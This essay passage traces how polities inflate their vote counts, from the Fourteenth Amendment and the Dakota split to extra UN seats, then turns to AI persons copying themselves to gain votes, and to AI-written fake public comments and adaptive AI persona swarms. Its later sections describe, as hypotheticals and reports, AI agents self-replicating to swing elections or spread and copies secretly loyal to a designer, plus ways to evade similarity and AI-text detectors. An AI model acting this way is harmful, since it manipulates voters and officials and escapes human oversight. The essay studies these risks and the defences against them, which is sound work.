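The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, which threatened to make the problem worse. Freed people would now count in full toward representation, so the defeated Southern states would gain seats even though they had no intention of letting freedmen vote.

One possible answer was to count only voters. Rosin's *Who Is Excluded from the Basis of Representation?* describes how Congress considered and rejected basing seats on registered voters or on citizens alone. James Blaine, a congressman from Maine, warned that counting voters would make every state scramble to create more of them. He was probably right, because counting only voters removes the reward for holding people without rights but gives each state a reason to hand out votes carelessly.

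The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 instead counted "the whole number of persons in each State", still excluding Indians not taxed, and added a penalty. If a state denied the vote to some of its adult male citizens, for any reason except rebellion or crime, it would lose the same proportion of its counted population. The calculation of this proportion left out women, so a state that shut out 40 per cent of these men would lose 40 per cent of its count.

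Congress never enforced the penalty. From the 1890s Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep nearly all Black citizens from voting, but kept every seat they gained by counting those citizens. This gave white voters in these states a larger advantage than slaveholders had under the three-fifths rule, because each person kept from voting now counted in full. Federal protection of Black citizens' right to vote, much the same remedy Morris had proposed in 1787, finally ended the arrangement after 1965.

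In September 2026 the Trump administration reopened the question of whom to count by proposing to exclude immigrants without permanent legal status from the count used to divide House seats after the 2030 census. The administration argues in the proposed rule that they are not "true inhabitants", according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026). The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that people had filed nearly 150,000 comments by 2 November, most of them against the proposal.

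When the first Trump administration tried something similar in 2020, it said that states shouldn't gain seats by encouraging illegal immigration. Like Paterson's, this is an argument about incentives, but California doesn't own or control its immigrants, who can move to another state. The effect may also be smaller than either party expects. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that excluding undocumented immigrants would have moved three seats, from California, Florida and Texas to Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. Pew's estimate didn't cover people who are in the country legally but temporarily, whom the new proposal would also exclude. The proposal's main difficulty is the phrase "whole number of persons". Rosin argues that Congress chose it after deciding against a count of citizens, and that it now covers everyone living in a state.

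### Two Dakotas

Dividing a state in two leaves the total number of House seats about the same but adds two senators, because every state has two regardless of size. The East India Company's rule of one vote per shareholder rewarded splitting shareholdings for the same reason.

By the 1880s Dakota Territory had more than enough people to become a state, and Republicans expected to win it. North Dakota Studies' *Early Settlement of North Dakota* describes how the party pressed to admit it as two states, with four senators. The 1890 census found about 540,000 people in the two Dakotas. They had three representatives, the same number they would have had as a single state, but four senators instead of two and seven presidential electors instead of five.

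New states need Congress's approval, which held up the plan for years. Democrats delayed admitting the western territories because they expected the new states to elect Republicans, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Territorial Timeline*. After Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1888, the outgoing Democratic president, Grover Cleveland, gave in. On 22 February 1889 he signed an act that divided Dakota in two and allowed both halves, along with Montana and Washington, to become states. Republicans won all four of the Dakotas' Senate seats (Gigafact, 2020).

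Party advantage was only one reason for dividing Dakota Territory. Snopes' *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?* cites others that the historian Elwyn Robinson identified, and many settlers in the south had wanted their own state for years. Both halves were real communities that easily passed the usual threshold of 60,000 people. The new states did not stay solidly Republican, and by 1893 a Democrat and an independent held two of their four Senate seats.

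### The British Empire's six votes

Each member of the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had one vote in its Assembly. Britain was a member, and so were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, which were all part of its empire. Many American senators objected that Britain would have six votes and the United States one.

In October 1919 the US Senate voted 40 to 38 against an amendment that would have given the United States as many votes in the League of Nations as Britain and its self-governing dominions, which had six, including New Zealand's (*The League of Nations*, Rangitikei Advocate and Manawatu Argus, 1919). In March 1920 the Senate adopted a milder condition by 57 to 20 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*). Until the votes were equal, the United States would consider itself bound by the League's decisions only if Congress had agreed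 beforehand. Later that month the Senate failed to approve the treaty, and the United States never joined the League.

President Woodrow Wilson had a good reply to the complaint about Britain's six votes. Most League decisions had to be unanimous, so the United States could have blocked them alone, however many votes Britain had. The exceptions included the admission of new members, which required a two-thirds vote of the Assembly.

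The six didn't always agree, either. The dominions' governments answered to their own voters, and Canada spent years trying to weaken the League's central promise to defend its members' territory. India's seat was much closer to an extra British vote. The first person to speak for India at the peace conference that created the League was Edwin Montagu, the British cabinet minister responsible for governing India.

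### The Soviet Union's three votes

Soviet leaders remembered the six votes when the Allies planned a successor to the League. In February 1944 the Soviet Union changed its constitution to let its sixteen republics conduct their own foreign relations. Moscow still firmly controlled the republics, but the change made them look a little more like countries, as a title deed had made a squire's servant look like a landowner.

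That August, at the Dumbarton Oaks conference in Washington, the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, asked for all sixteen to become founding members of the United Nations. President Franklin Roosevelt thought the United States might as well ask for 48 seats, one for each of its states. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, told Gromyko that the request was "out of order" and might wreck the talks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Stettinius Diary*, he suggested raising it once the new organisation existed, and Gromyko agreed to drop it for the rest of the conference.

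By the Yalta summit in February 1945 the Soviets had cut their request to two or three republics, chosen from Ukraine, Byelorussia (now Belarus) and Lithuania. American officials prepared a list of objections, printed as the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Memorandum*. The first objection was that none of the republics had signed the wartime declaration that was supposed to qualify a country for founding membership.

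Roosevelt agreed to support two extra seats anyway. He wanted Joseph Stalin to help fight Japan, join the new organisation and accept the American plan for voting in its Security Council. Winston Churchill was sympathetic because he wanted a seat for India, which Britain still ruled. In return, Stalin and Churchill promised to support extra votes for the United States if Roosevelt asked for them, but the Americans dropped the idea after newspapers learned of the deal and the public objected.

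Ukraine and Byelorussia joined as founding members, so the Soviet Union had three of the 51 votes in the UN General Assembly. If all sixteen Soviet republics had joined, it would have had about a quarter of the votes. In principle, the two republics had no better claim to membership than a US state such as Texas. But the Philippines, still an American possession, also became a founding member, so none of the three leaders was in a strong position to criticize the others.

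Two extra votes were also a fairly minor concession, because the Assembly mostly makes recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, and there the Soviet Union had one seat and a veto, as did the United States, Britain, France and China. A veto protects its holder from being outvoted, however many members others create, but it is practical only if few members hold one. If all 51 founders had held one, the organisation could hardly have decided anything.

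### Who controls admission

If the Soviets had followed Stettinius's advice and waited, they would almost certainly have got no extra seats. Under the UN Charter, a new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Rivals with the power to refuse new members can stop a government from adding obedient ones, as long as they remain rivals. This power is a stronger defence than counting citizens or voters, because it doesn't depend on a definition that a state can satisfy on paper.

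The power to refuse extra seats does little at a founding, when there are no established members to use it and a large participant can threaten to leave. North Carolina and the Soviet Union both got their terms at foundings. In Dakota's case, control of admission had passed to the party that expected to gain the senators.

Control of admission can also shut out applicants who have done nothing wrong. Dakotans went without a vote in Congress for years because of how they were expected to vote. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed applications from countries friendly to the West, while Western governments denied Soviet allies the votes they needed. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its support for one applicant depend on the admission of others. The two sides nevertheless ended the deadlock with such a trade in December 1955,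 and sixteen countries joined on the same day.

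## Proposals for AI copies that hold a vote

Existing members of the United Nations decide whether to admit each new country. In a democracy, by contrast, a citizen's child gets a vote on growing up, without anyone's approval. If some AI systems were persons who deserved a vote on similar terms, they could add voters by copying themselves as fast as they could find the hardware.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has been raising this problem for over a decade. In *Keynote Address* (2018), he imagines an AI that wakes up in a laboratory and announces that it is a person, and nobody can prove it wrong. It has read the U.S. Constitution and asks for two rights that humans already have, the right to vote and the right to procreate. It procreates by copying itself or combining with another algorithm. Calo thinks a democracy couldn't grant both rights, because the AI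 could then "vote early and vote often". He posed the same choice in The Washington Times (2015), asking which right we would take away.

The choice need not be all or nothing, because a law can limit a right without abolishing it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change equal voting or regulate the making of minds. They note that an electorate made up mostly of digital minds would control taxes, welfare payments and the rules of property, as well as who holds office. If every instance had a vote, that control would go to whoever copied fastest, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, and the winner wouldn't have to persuade anybody.

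Shulman and Bostrom also suggest testing whether a restriction is fair by asking if we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. A restriction that passes is based on what a being can do, regardless of what it is made of. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how often they did it. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

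### What counts as one AI voter?

Officials can't limit or share out votes until they know what to count. *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, reviews the main candidates. To see how much their counts differ, imagine a firm that has trained two separate models and runs them on 1,000 servers. The firm is running a million conversations, half of which switch from one model to the other partway through.

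| What counts as one voter | Voters at the firm | How to get another |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 2 | Train a slightly different model |
| A stable character that a model produces | 2 | Write another character |
| A server running a model | 1,000 | Rent another server |
| A whole conversation | 1,000,000 | Open another conversation |
| One model's part in one conversation | 1,500,000 | Open another conversation, or switch models |
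| A single step of computation | Billions | Generate more text |
| A family of copies | 2 | Pass a copy off as a new mind |

Beckmann and Butlin describe how philosophers have narrowed down these candidates. David Chalmers rejects the model, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Servers are also a poor fit, since one conversation may move between data centres in New York, Texas and California while each server handles many conversations at once. Derek Shiller suggests first looking for the right pattern of activity, then asking which machines it runs on. This approach also leads towards the conversation, and Chalmers settles on the whole conversation, even when the model changes.

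Beckmann and Butlin prefer one model's part in a conversation, because a model predicts each new word using intermediate results it stored while processing every earlier word, rather than just rereading the text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting the 101st word (or piece of a word) uses 64,000 of these links to earlier processing. Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. He thinks that if anything is conscious, it can only be the hardware or a single step of computation. A step lasts a fraction of a second, which is too short to cast a vote.

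Chris Register's criterion seems the most useful for elections. He argues that a being needs reasonably coherent desires before anything can count as good or bad for it. A voter presumably needs them too, and a model that argues for higher taxes in one conversation and lower taxes in the next has no single vote to cast. This favours counting conversations, which is also the answer a controller would like best, because opening one costs almost nothing. (Most of them would be over long before polling day.)

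Officials could instead ask the AIs where the boundaries between them lie. Leonard Dung and Register argue that these boundaries should follow an AI's own concern for its welfare, if it has any. But according to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues have shown that how people frame an AI's identity can change its behaviour and what it reports about itself. A firm that wanted more votes could therefore train each instance to care only about its own welfare.

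Lawyers face a similar difficulty when an AI causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The paper asks whether these are one agent or eighteen, since copies may share goals, compete, or do some of each. It proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Because the company would hold the money and computing power, the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time, each company should behave like a single agent with one set of goals.

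That could work well for lawsuits, but it would be a poor basis for an electoral roll. AIs with a common goal have a reason to pool their resources in one company, but giving each company a vote would encourage them to form many companies instead.

Deciding how to count AIs is a little easier if the law can count them differently for different purposes, as Jones and colleagues suggest in work cited by Beckmann and Butlin. Most proposals for AI voters avoid this problem by assuming AI persons who last for years and keep their own memories.

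### Waiting periods and yearly limits

In a 2015 blog post, *how robots and monsters might break*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described "fission/fusion monsters" that could split into a million individuals, claim a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merge again and keep the proceeds. He argued that individual rights rest on the assumption that we can count individuals and that they stay separate.

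In the part of the draft paper *Strange Intelligence* published as *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a wealthy AI called Robo-Elon that makes a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for the November elections. An obvious response is to make new copies wait before they can vote. Eighteen years would be hard to justify, since the copies are mature from the start. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, which he gives as a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, but still expects political chaos after a few elections. He also considers letting each AI person copy itself only once a year, which would prevent a sudden million copies but still let the population double every year.

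A hypothetical country has a constant one million human voters and starts with a thousand AI voters. Every AI person makes one copy a year and none die, so after *t* years there are 1,000 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> AI people. If each new copy must wait seven years to vote, the number of AI voters is the number of AI people who existed seven years earlier.

| Year | AI persons | AI voters if copies vote at once | AI voters with a seven-year wait |
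|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 | 8,000 |
| 15 | 32,768,000 | 32,768,000 | 256,000 |
| 17 | 131,072,000 | 131,072,000 | 1,024,000 |

Without a waiting period, AI voters outnumber the humans in year 10. A seven-year wait delays this until year 17, and an eighteen-year wait would delay it until year 28. Like the rule that Parliament made after the Durham election, a waiting period stops people from creating voters just before an election, but not from creating them far enough in advance. A seven-year wait would also defeat the monster that splits before an election and merges straight afterwards, because its parts would have to live separately for seven years before they could vote.

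The wait is also harsh on the AI persons. Their population doubles seven times while a copy waits, so from year seven onwards only one in 128 of them can vote. Even with so many excluded, the rule eventually fails to protect the humans' majority.

A better limit would apply to families of copies, each consisting of an original AI and all its descendants. If each of the thousand families could add only one member a year, there would be 11,000 AI voters after ten years, and they wouldn't outnumber the humans for a thousand years. But officials would have to know which family every AI belonged to, and by year ten, the eleven members of each family would be competing for one permit a year.

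Waiting periods for voters don't stop copies from being counted for other purposes. Schwitzgebel's Robo-Elon could make its million duplicates the day before a census. After the 2020 census, the average seat in the U.S. House of Representatives represented about 760,000 people, so the duplicates could win their state an extra seat before any of them voted. They might also apply for unemployment benefits and places at community college. Schwitzgebel thinks society would have to either risk chaos or treat the duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

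### Bonds, permits and illegal copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest slowing reproduction itself, either by requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs or by having the state issue a fixed number of permits.

A bond raises the price of each vote, but perhaps not by much, because digital minds may be very cheap to keep. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a bond to cover a digital mind's energy would be 1/120 of the bond to cover a human's for the same period. A government could demand a much larger bond to discourage copying, but then only the rich could afford to copy themselves.

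A permit system also has to deal with copies made without a permit. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Shulman and Bostrom both worked, once asked readers of the web forum LessWrong how democracy could survive in a world of "ems", or human minds running as software, which the economist Robin Hanson has written about at length. In the resulting discussion, *Ideas wanted*, one reader predicted that licensing would go wrong. Unlicensed copies might become an oppressed majority if they had no rights. If every copy instead gained full rights once it existed, the government would have to crack down brutally on illegal copying.

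Bostrom and Shulman lean towards limiting rights. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, even if those copies matter morally as much as anyone else. Such a limit would remove much of the reason to make them. But a copy doesn't choose how it is made, so it would lose political power because of someone else's crime.

One LessWrong reader wanted to punish the copier instead, by transferring all the copier's property and legal rights to the illegal clone. Another replied that the original might not mind, since the clone would be just like it, and that a hundred clones might each get a hundredth of a vote and too little money to live on. Bostrom and Shulman argue more generally that punishing individuals may not deter minds that would willingly sacrifice themselves for a cause. They suggest aiming the penalty at the group's goals or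 at whoever created it. For instance, a court could void the election that the copies had swung.

Enforcing any of these penalties requires finding the copies. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would need to know what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. That might protect people's secrets, but a government able to search every mind could also search its opponents' minds.

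Limiting the hardware wouldn't be enough either. Schwitzgebel points out that an AI person could run more duplicates by slowing them to a hundredth of the normal speed. If each had a vote, the same chips could support one ordinary voter or a hundred very slow ones. Officials could give slower minds less voting power, but then voting power would depend on computing power, as it once depended on tax in rural Sweden. The LessWrong readers had considered the opposite case, an em that runs ten times faster than a human and so experiences a four-year term as forty years. One asked whether it should have ten times the voting power, and another objected that this would give the rich more power.

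### Sharing one vote among copies

A law could limit the total votes that an AI and its copies hold, rather than the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. Under this rule, the thousand AI voters in the example and their copies would always have a thousand votes in total. Each AI person would have 1/1,024 of a vote in year ten and 1/131,072 in year seventeen.

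As long as every copy's share counts in full, this rule passes both tests for shareholder votes, because neither splitting nor merging changes the total. It also removes the race to make copies, since nobody gains by copying faster. A LessWrong reader who proposed the same rule noted that if copies keep their original's opinions, the political balance shifts only when someone changes their mind.

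The rule for dividing a vote among copies matters a great deal, though. Suppose an AI called Ada makes one copy, Bea, and Bea then makes 998 copies of herself. If the law divides one vote equally among all thousand, Ada is left with a thousandth of a vote, and Bea and her copies have gained nearly all of Ada's share. If Bea has to share only her own half, Ada keeps half a vote, and Bea and each of her copies have 1/1,998. This is fairer to Ada, but one of Bea's copies might grow into a thoughtful citizen with a life quite unlike Bea's and still have almost no say.

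Theft would be another problem. Bostrom and Shulman note that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. If the rule were carelessly written, someone who stole Ada's file and made 999 obedient copies could also take most of her vote. The law would have to deny a share of it to copies made without her consent, which would again punish the copies.

Proposals must also settle what happens to a copy's share of the vote when the copy is deleted. If the share passes to related copies, they gain whenever one of them is deleted, so a faction that wants more power has a motive to delete the others. If the share lapses, AI voters lose their votes over time. That could happen quickly, because Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to cause digital minds to be replaced with newer ones very often.

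The hardest case is a new mind that isn't quite a copy. In *New in Draft*, two AI persons called Shriya and Alaleh have an infant whose starting settings blend their own, and they raise it slowly to maturity. Schwitzgebel also imagines parents choosing a nearly grown mind from a library and adjusting it to their preferences. If children like these get a full vote, a controller could make a million near-copies and call them children. If they only share their parents' votes, AI families will lose voting power relative to human families with every generation. The LessWrong reader avoided this inequality by applying the rule to human children too, so a couple and their three children would share two votes.

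### When copies disagree

Sharing votes among a family of copies assumes that they are more like one person than many, which may stop being true. Schwitzgebel imagines a person named Shriya who duplicates herself. One Shriya keeps working as a scientist while the other stays home with the baby. Their memories, habits and values drift apart, and before long they might well disagree about childcare or the research budget.

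Even copies that are only a few hours old could disagree. Schwitzgebel mentions Hanson's idea that people could make a thousand duplicates of themselves to think through a difficult decision, such as whether to marry someone. If 900 of them reach the same answer, the original should probably follow it, but the other hundred came to a different conclusion despite beginning as the same person.

Copies can still help a controller win a vote when some of them disagree with it, but they help less, because each copy that votes for the rival cancels out one that obeys. A thousand copies give the controller a net 800 votes if 90 per cent of them agree with it, 200 if 60 per cent do, and none if they split evenly. In the example, if the AI population split 60 to 40 in year ten, it would give its favourite a lead of 204,800 votes, and humans would have to vote more than 60 to 40 the other way to cancel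 it. If agreement among a controller's copies fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the controller would need four times as many copies to keep the same lead, which would take two years at one doubling a year.

How much copies disagree also depends on what they want. Two copies of a greedy man may become rivals because each wants the money for himself, while two copies of a woman who wants to end whaling still share that goal. Bostrom and Shulman call goals like hers *non-indexical*, meaning they don't refer to the person who has them, and note that copying an AI with such goals produces a population with identical motives. Many political causes are non-indexical, so copies could quarrel over money and careers and still vote together.

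*Ideas wanted* gives another reason to expect loyal copies to spread. If a copy changes its mind, whoever made it to win elections has wasted their money, so controllers would choose minds that don't change. One reader suggested letting copies vote only after a moderate delay, once they had had time to diverge. The reader thought that requiring a set amount of divergence would be too easy to cheat. Another reader objected that if a government told copies how to differ so that they would vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

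Reliable copies could also protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold humans' rights and would still want to when they designed the next generation. This might be the most practical way for a small human minority to stay safe, but it would also mean creating far more obedient voters than any eighteenth-century duke controlled. Shulman and Bostrom admit that people would probably object to genetically engineering human children to have particular attitudes. Humans would also have to trust whoever designed the majority, since a majority secretly loyal to its designer would be very hard to outvote.

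### Smaller votes for similar or doubtful voters

If the problem is that copies think alike, the law could give less weight to voters who resemble many others. Copies would gain weight as they became less alike, and the law would not need a waiting period or a record of who copied whom.

One simple way to do this is to score how similar each pair of voters is, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. A voter's weight is then 1 divided by the sum of their similarity scores with everyone, including themselves. If *n* copies all have a similarity of *s* to each other and nothing in common with anyone else, their total vote is

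*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

| Similarity between copies | Total votes for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

The formula works rather well against honest copies, since even half-similar copies get only two votes between them. But a controller can lower the similarity scores by changing everything about the copies except their politics, for example by giving each one a random favourite colour, a different accent and an invented childhood. Officials could compare the stored files instead, but a programmer can rearrange the numbers in many models without changing how they behave. If officials compared political opinions directly, they would punish agreement itself, and each supporter's vote would count for less as a party became more popular.

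Humans would lose voting power as well. A thousand villagers who went to the same school, church and pub might easily score 0.1 with each other, and would then have about ten votes in total.

Another LessWrong reader proposed replacing elections with a composite mind that would govern, made from memories contributed by each person. Duplicate memories would be removed so that nobody could gain influence by copying themselves. This would work against exact copies, but invented memories might still count as new contributions. People would also have no way to vote the composite mind out.

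Schwitzgebel considers smaller votes for another reason, doubt about whether an AI is a person. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he imagines an AI called Billy who has a 15 per cent chance of deserving full rights, and who might therefore get 15 per cent of a citizen's vote. He warns that large numbers of Billies could still sway elections. In the doubling example, votes of this size would delay the AI majority only from year ten to year thirteen. People would also struggle to agree on the percentage, especially once election results depended on it.

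Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy rights" would be more workable. AI persons of doubtful status could have full rights in some areas, such as speech and protection from assault, and none in others. He thinks it would be easier to justify withholding rights such as voting and reproduction, because combining easy reproduction with full votes is so risky. That would settle Calo's dilemma by refusing both requests. He would still prefer that nobody created such beings unless truly necessary.

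### Designing AI persons to reproduce slowly

Schwitzgebel himself suggests a *Policy of Humanlike Design* for AI persons who clearly deserve equal rights. Developers would build them so that reproduction was about as slow and demanding as it is for humans, who go through pregnancy and years of childcare, and whose babies can't have babies for at least fifteen years. If AI persons could double their numbers only every twenty years, the thousand in the example would take two centuries to outnumber a million humans. Equal voting could continue unchanged, without fractional votes, family records or similarity scores.

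Schwitzgebel accepts that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive. He also points out that a mind that can be backed up can almost certainly be duplicated. The owner of a backup only has to start it before the original dies. A design that reliably prevented duplication might therefore have to prevent backups too, in which case AI persons would die of accidents that a backup would have let them survive.

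Slowing reproduction also limits only growth, not the starting number. If a firm started by building 600,000 AI persons, they would outnumber the million humans after one doubling, so the policy would have to cover manufacturers as well as parents. Manufacturers would resist it, since low copying costs are much of the reason software is profitable. A country that ignored the policy could soon have a much larger digital workforce than one that obeyed it.

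A government could reduce that cost by applying the policy only to AI persons who will have a vote and letting firms copy ordinary AI tools as they do now. It would then need a reliable way to tell persons from tools, and every developer would have a strong commercial reason to claim that its best-selling system was a tool.

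## AI agents in public comments, petitions and online votes

Anyone can write to a government agency, and agencies rarely check who is writing. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Although the comments aren't votes, officials and politicians notice when thousands of them take the same side, so a controller can gain influence by inventing people who agree with him.

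### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its *net neutrality* rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received over 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

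Both sides of the net neutrality debate produced fake comments. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran a $4.2 million campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents per comment, according to Common Dreams (2021). The industry had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up people's responses. A college student who supported net neutrality used a simple program to send seven million fake comments, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

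The FCC repealed the rules. Unusually, it cited individual comments by number in its decision, according to *DOCKET*, a study of comments on federal rules (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The attorney general found that many of the fake comments had provided "cover" for the repeal. Her office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but four years after the repeal, three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

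These fakes were crude and easy to notice, since only 6 per cent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total. An AI model can word every comment differently, which removes the most obvious sign of fakery.

### Letters against clean-air rules

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for greater Los Angeles voted on rules to discourage gas heating by putting fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Its board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through a single company, CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted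 by Government Technology, revealed the company's role.

*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied, of whom two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't written could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. Several emails also came from one address but carried different people's names, and one email thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

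It is less clear that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company sells AI tools for personalising messages.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and the consultant who ran the campaign said in an interview for a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have mattered without being the main cause. The board sent the rules back to a committee. In March 2026 the regulator was still considering how to check the emails and whether to build a secure portal for future comments.

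Far fewer letters may have swayed a regulator's staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, hired a software company that uses AI, and that the company sent at least 85 letters about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The staff noted the local opposition and recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning, but neither explained what the money was for.

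Eighty-five letters can look like a large turnout to a local board that normally hears from a handful of people, though they would have gone unnoticed among the FCC's 22 million comments. A controller with a small budget will therefore do best by targeting small, obscure decisions, where each fake person has the most weight.

### Can officials recognise an AI letter?

Some agencies are considering software to screen out AI-written comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran the best-known test of whether officials can spot AI-written letters on their own. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new letters modelled on theirs. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written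 by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI letters, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, legislators answered the AI letters less often, by about four percentage points at most.

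A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed a human wrote the letter, since a busy office may send a standard answer to everything. But GPT-3 was also a poor writer by current standards. It signed one letter "Rebecca Johnson" but described the sender as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed the mismatch. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to look for letters with no local detail. That was sensible advice in 2023, but an AI agent can now look up details such as the name of the local high school.

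Detection software can also wrongly flag many letters written by people. Kreps and Kriner put its accuracy at close to 90 per cent. Suppose an agency gets 20,000 letters, 2,000 of them written by AI, and the software is right about nine in ten letters of each kind. It will flag 1,800 AI letters and 1,800 human ones, so half the flagged letters will be the work of people. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that paraphrasing or translation can fool detectors, and that their mistakes can affect some groups of writers more than others.

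Screening for AI text also doesn't show what officials need to know, which is whether the person named on a letter exists and agreed to send it. It can flag a genuine comment from someone with little English who had a chatbot write her letter, then read it and sent it. It can also miss a letter on which a canvasser forged a neighbour's signature by hand.

New Mexico has started asking. In August 2026 its environment department began emailing people who comment so that they can confirm or disown what they supposedly sent. The department had by then heard that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on a data centre's air permits might be fraudulent, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Three residents had told Source New Mexico that they spoke to canvassers for the project, expressed doubts or opposition,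 and gave their email addresses to get more information. Soon afterwards they received emails thanking them for their comments. (Nobody has shown that AI was involved.)

A confirmation email works well against impersonation because it reaches the real person, but it does not stop a controller who invents a person and opens an email account in that name.

### Fake crowds that adapt

AI personas can keep up an identity for months, whereas the fake people in a letter campaign need to exist for only one letter. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, and adjust to how people respond. The agents also need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

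A swarm of AI agents is persuasive because people treat the number who hold a view as evidence for it. This is reasonable when a thousand strangers reach the same conclusion independently, but if one controller runs all thousand accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the controller's own opinion, and readers can't tell. Platforms usually catch fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, but a swarm can vary its posting times, slang and arguments to look like separate people.

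It's much less certain that swarms of AI agents change many minds. During Russia's influence campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that human workers ran that campaign, with limits on speed and cost that AI would remove. To change minds, though, AI posts would still have to reach people who aren't already convinced.

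In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents with no special role joined people who were settling on a shared convention. The proportion of agents affected how strongly the group agreed, what it agreed on, and how much people felt the result was theirs. These effects didn't simply grow as agents were added, so a platform couldn't assume that halving the number of agents would halve their influence. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), which used AI agents in place of people, found no reliable advantage in spreading messages across sources when exposure was the same. This suggests that how often a message is seen may matter more than how many sources it seems to come from.

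Labeling AI-written messages may not help much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about as persuasive when people knew it came from an AI, which makes some sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Labels on individual messages also don't show that all members of a swarm have the same controller, which is the most important fact about it.

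### One agent per citizen

AI agents could also take part in politics openly, on behalf of real people. Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* proposes giving each citizen a voting agent because people don't have time to read every bill, which is a large part of why they elect representatives. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any bill.

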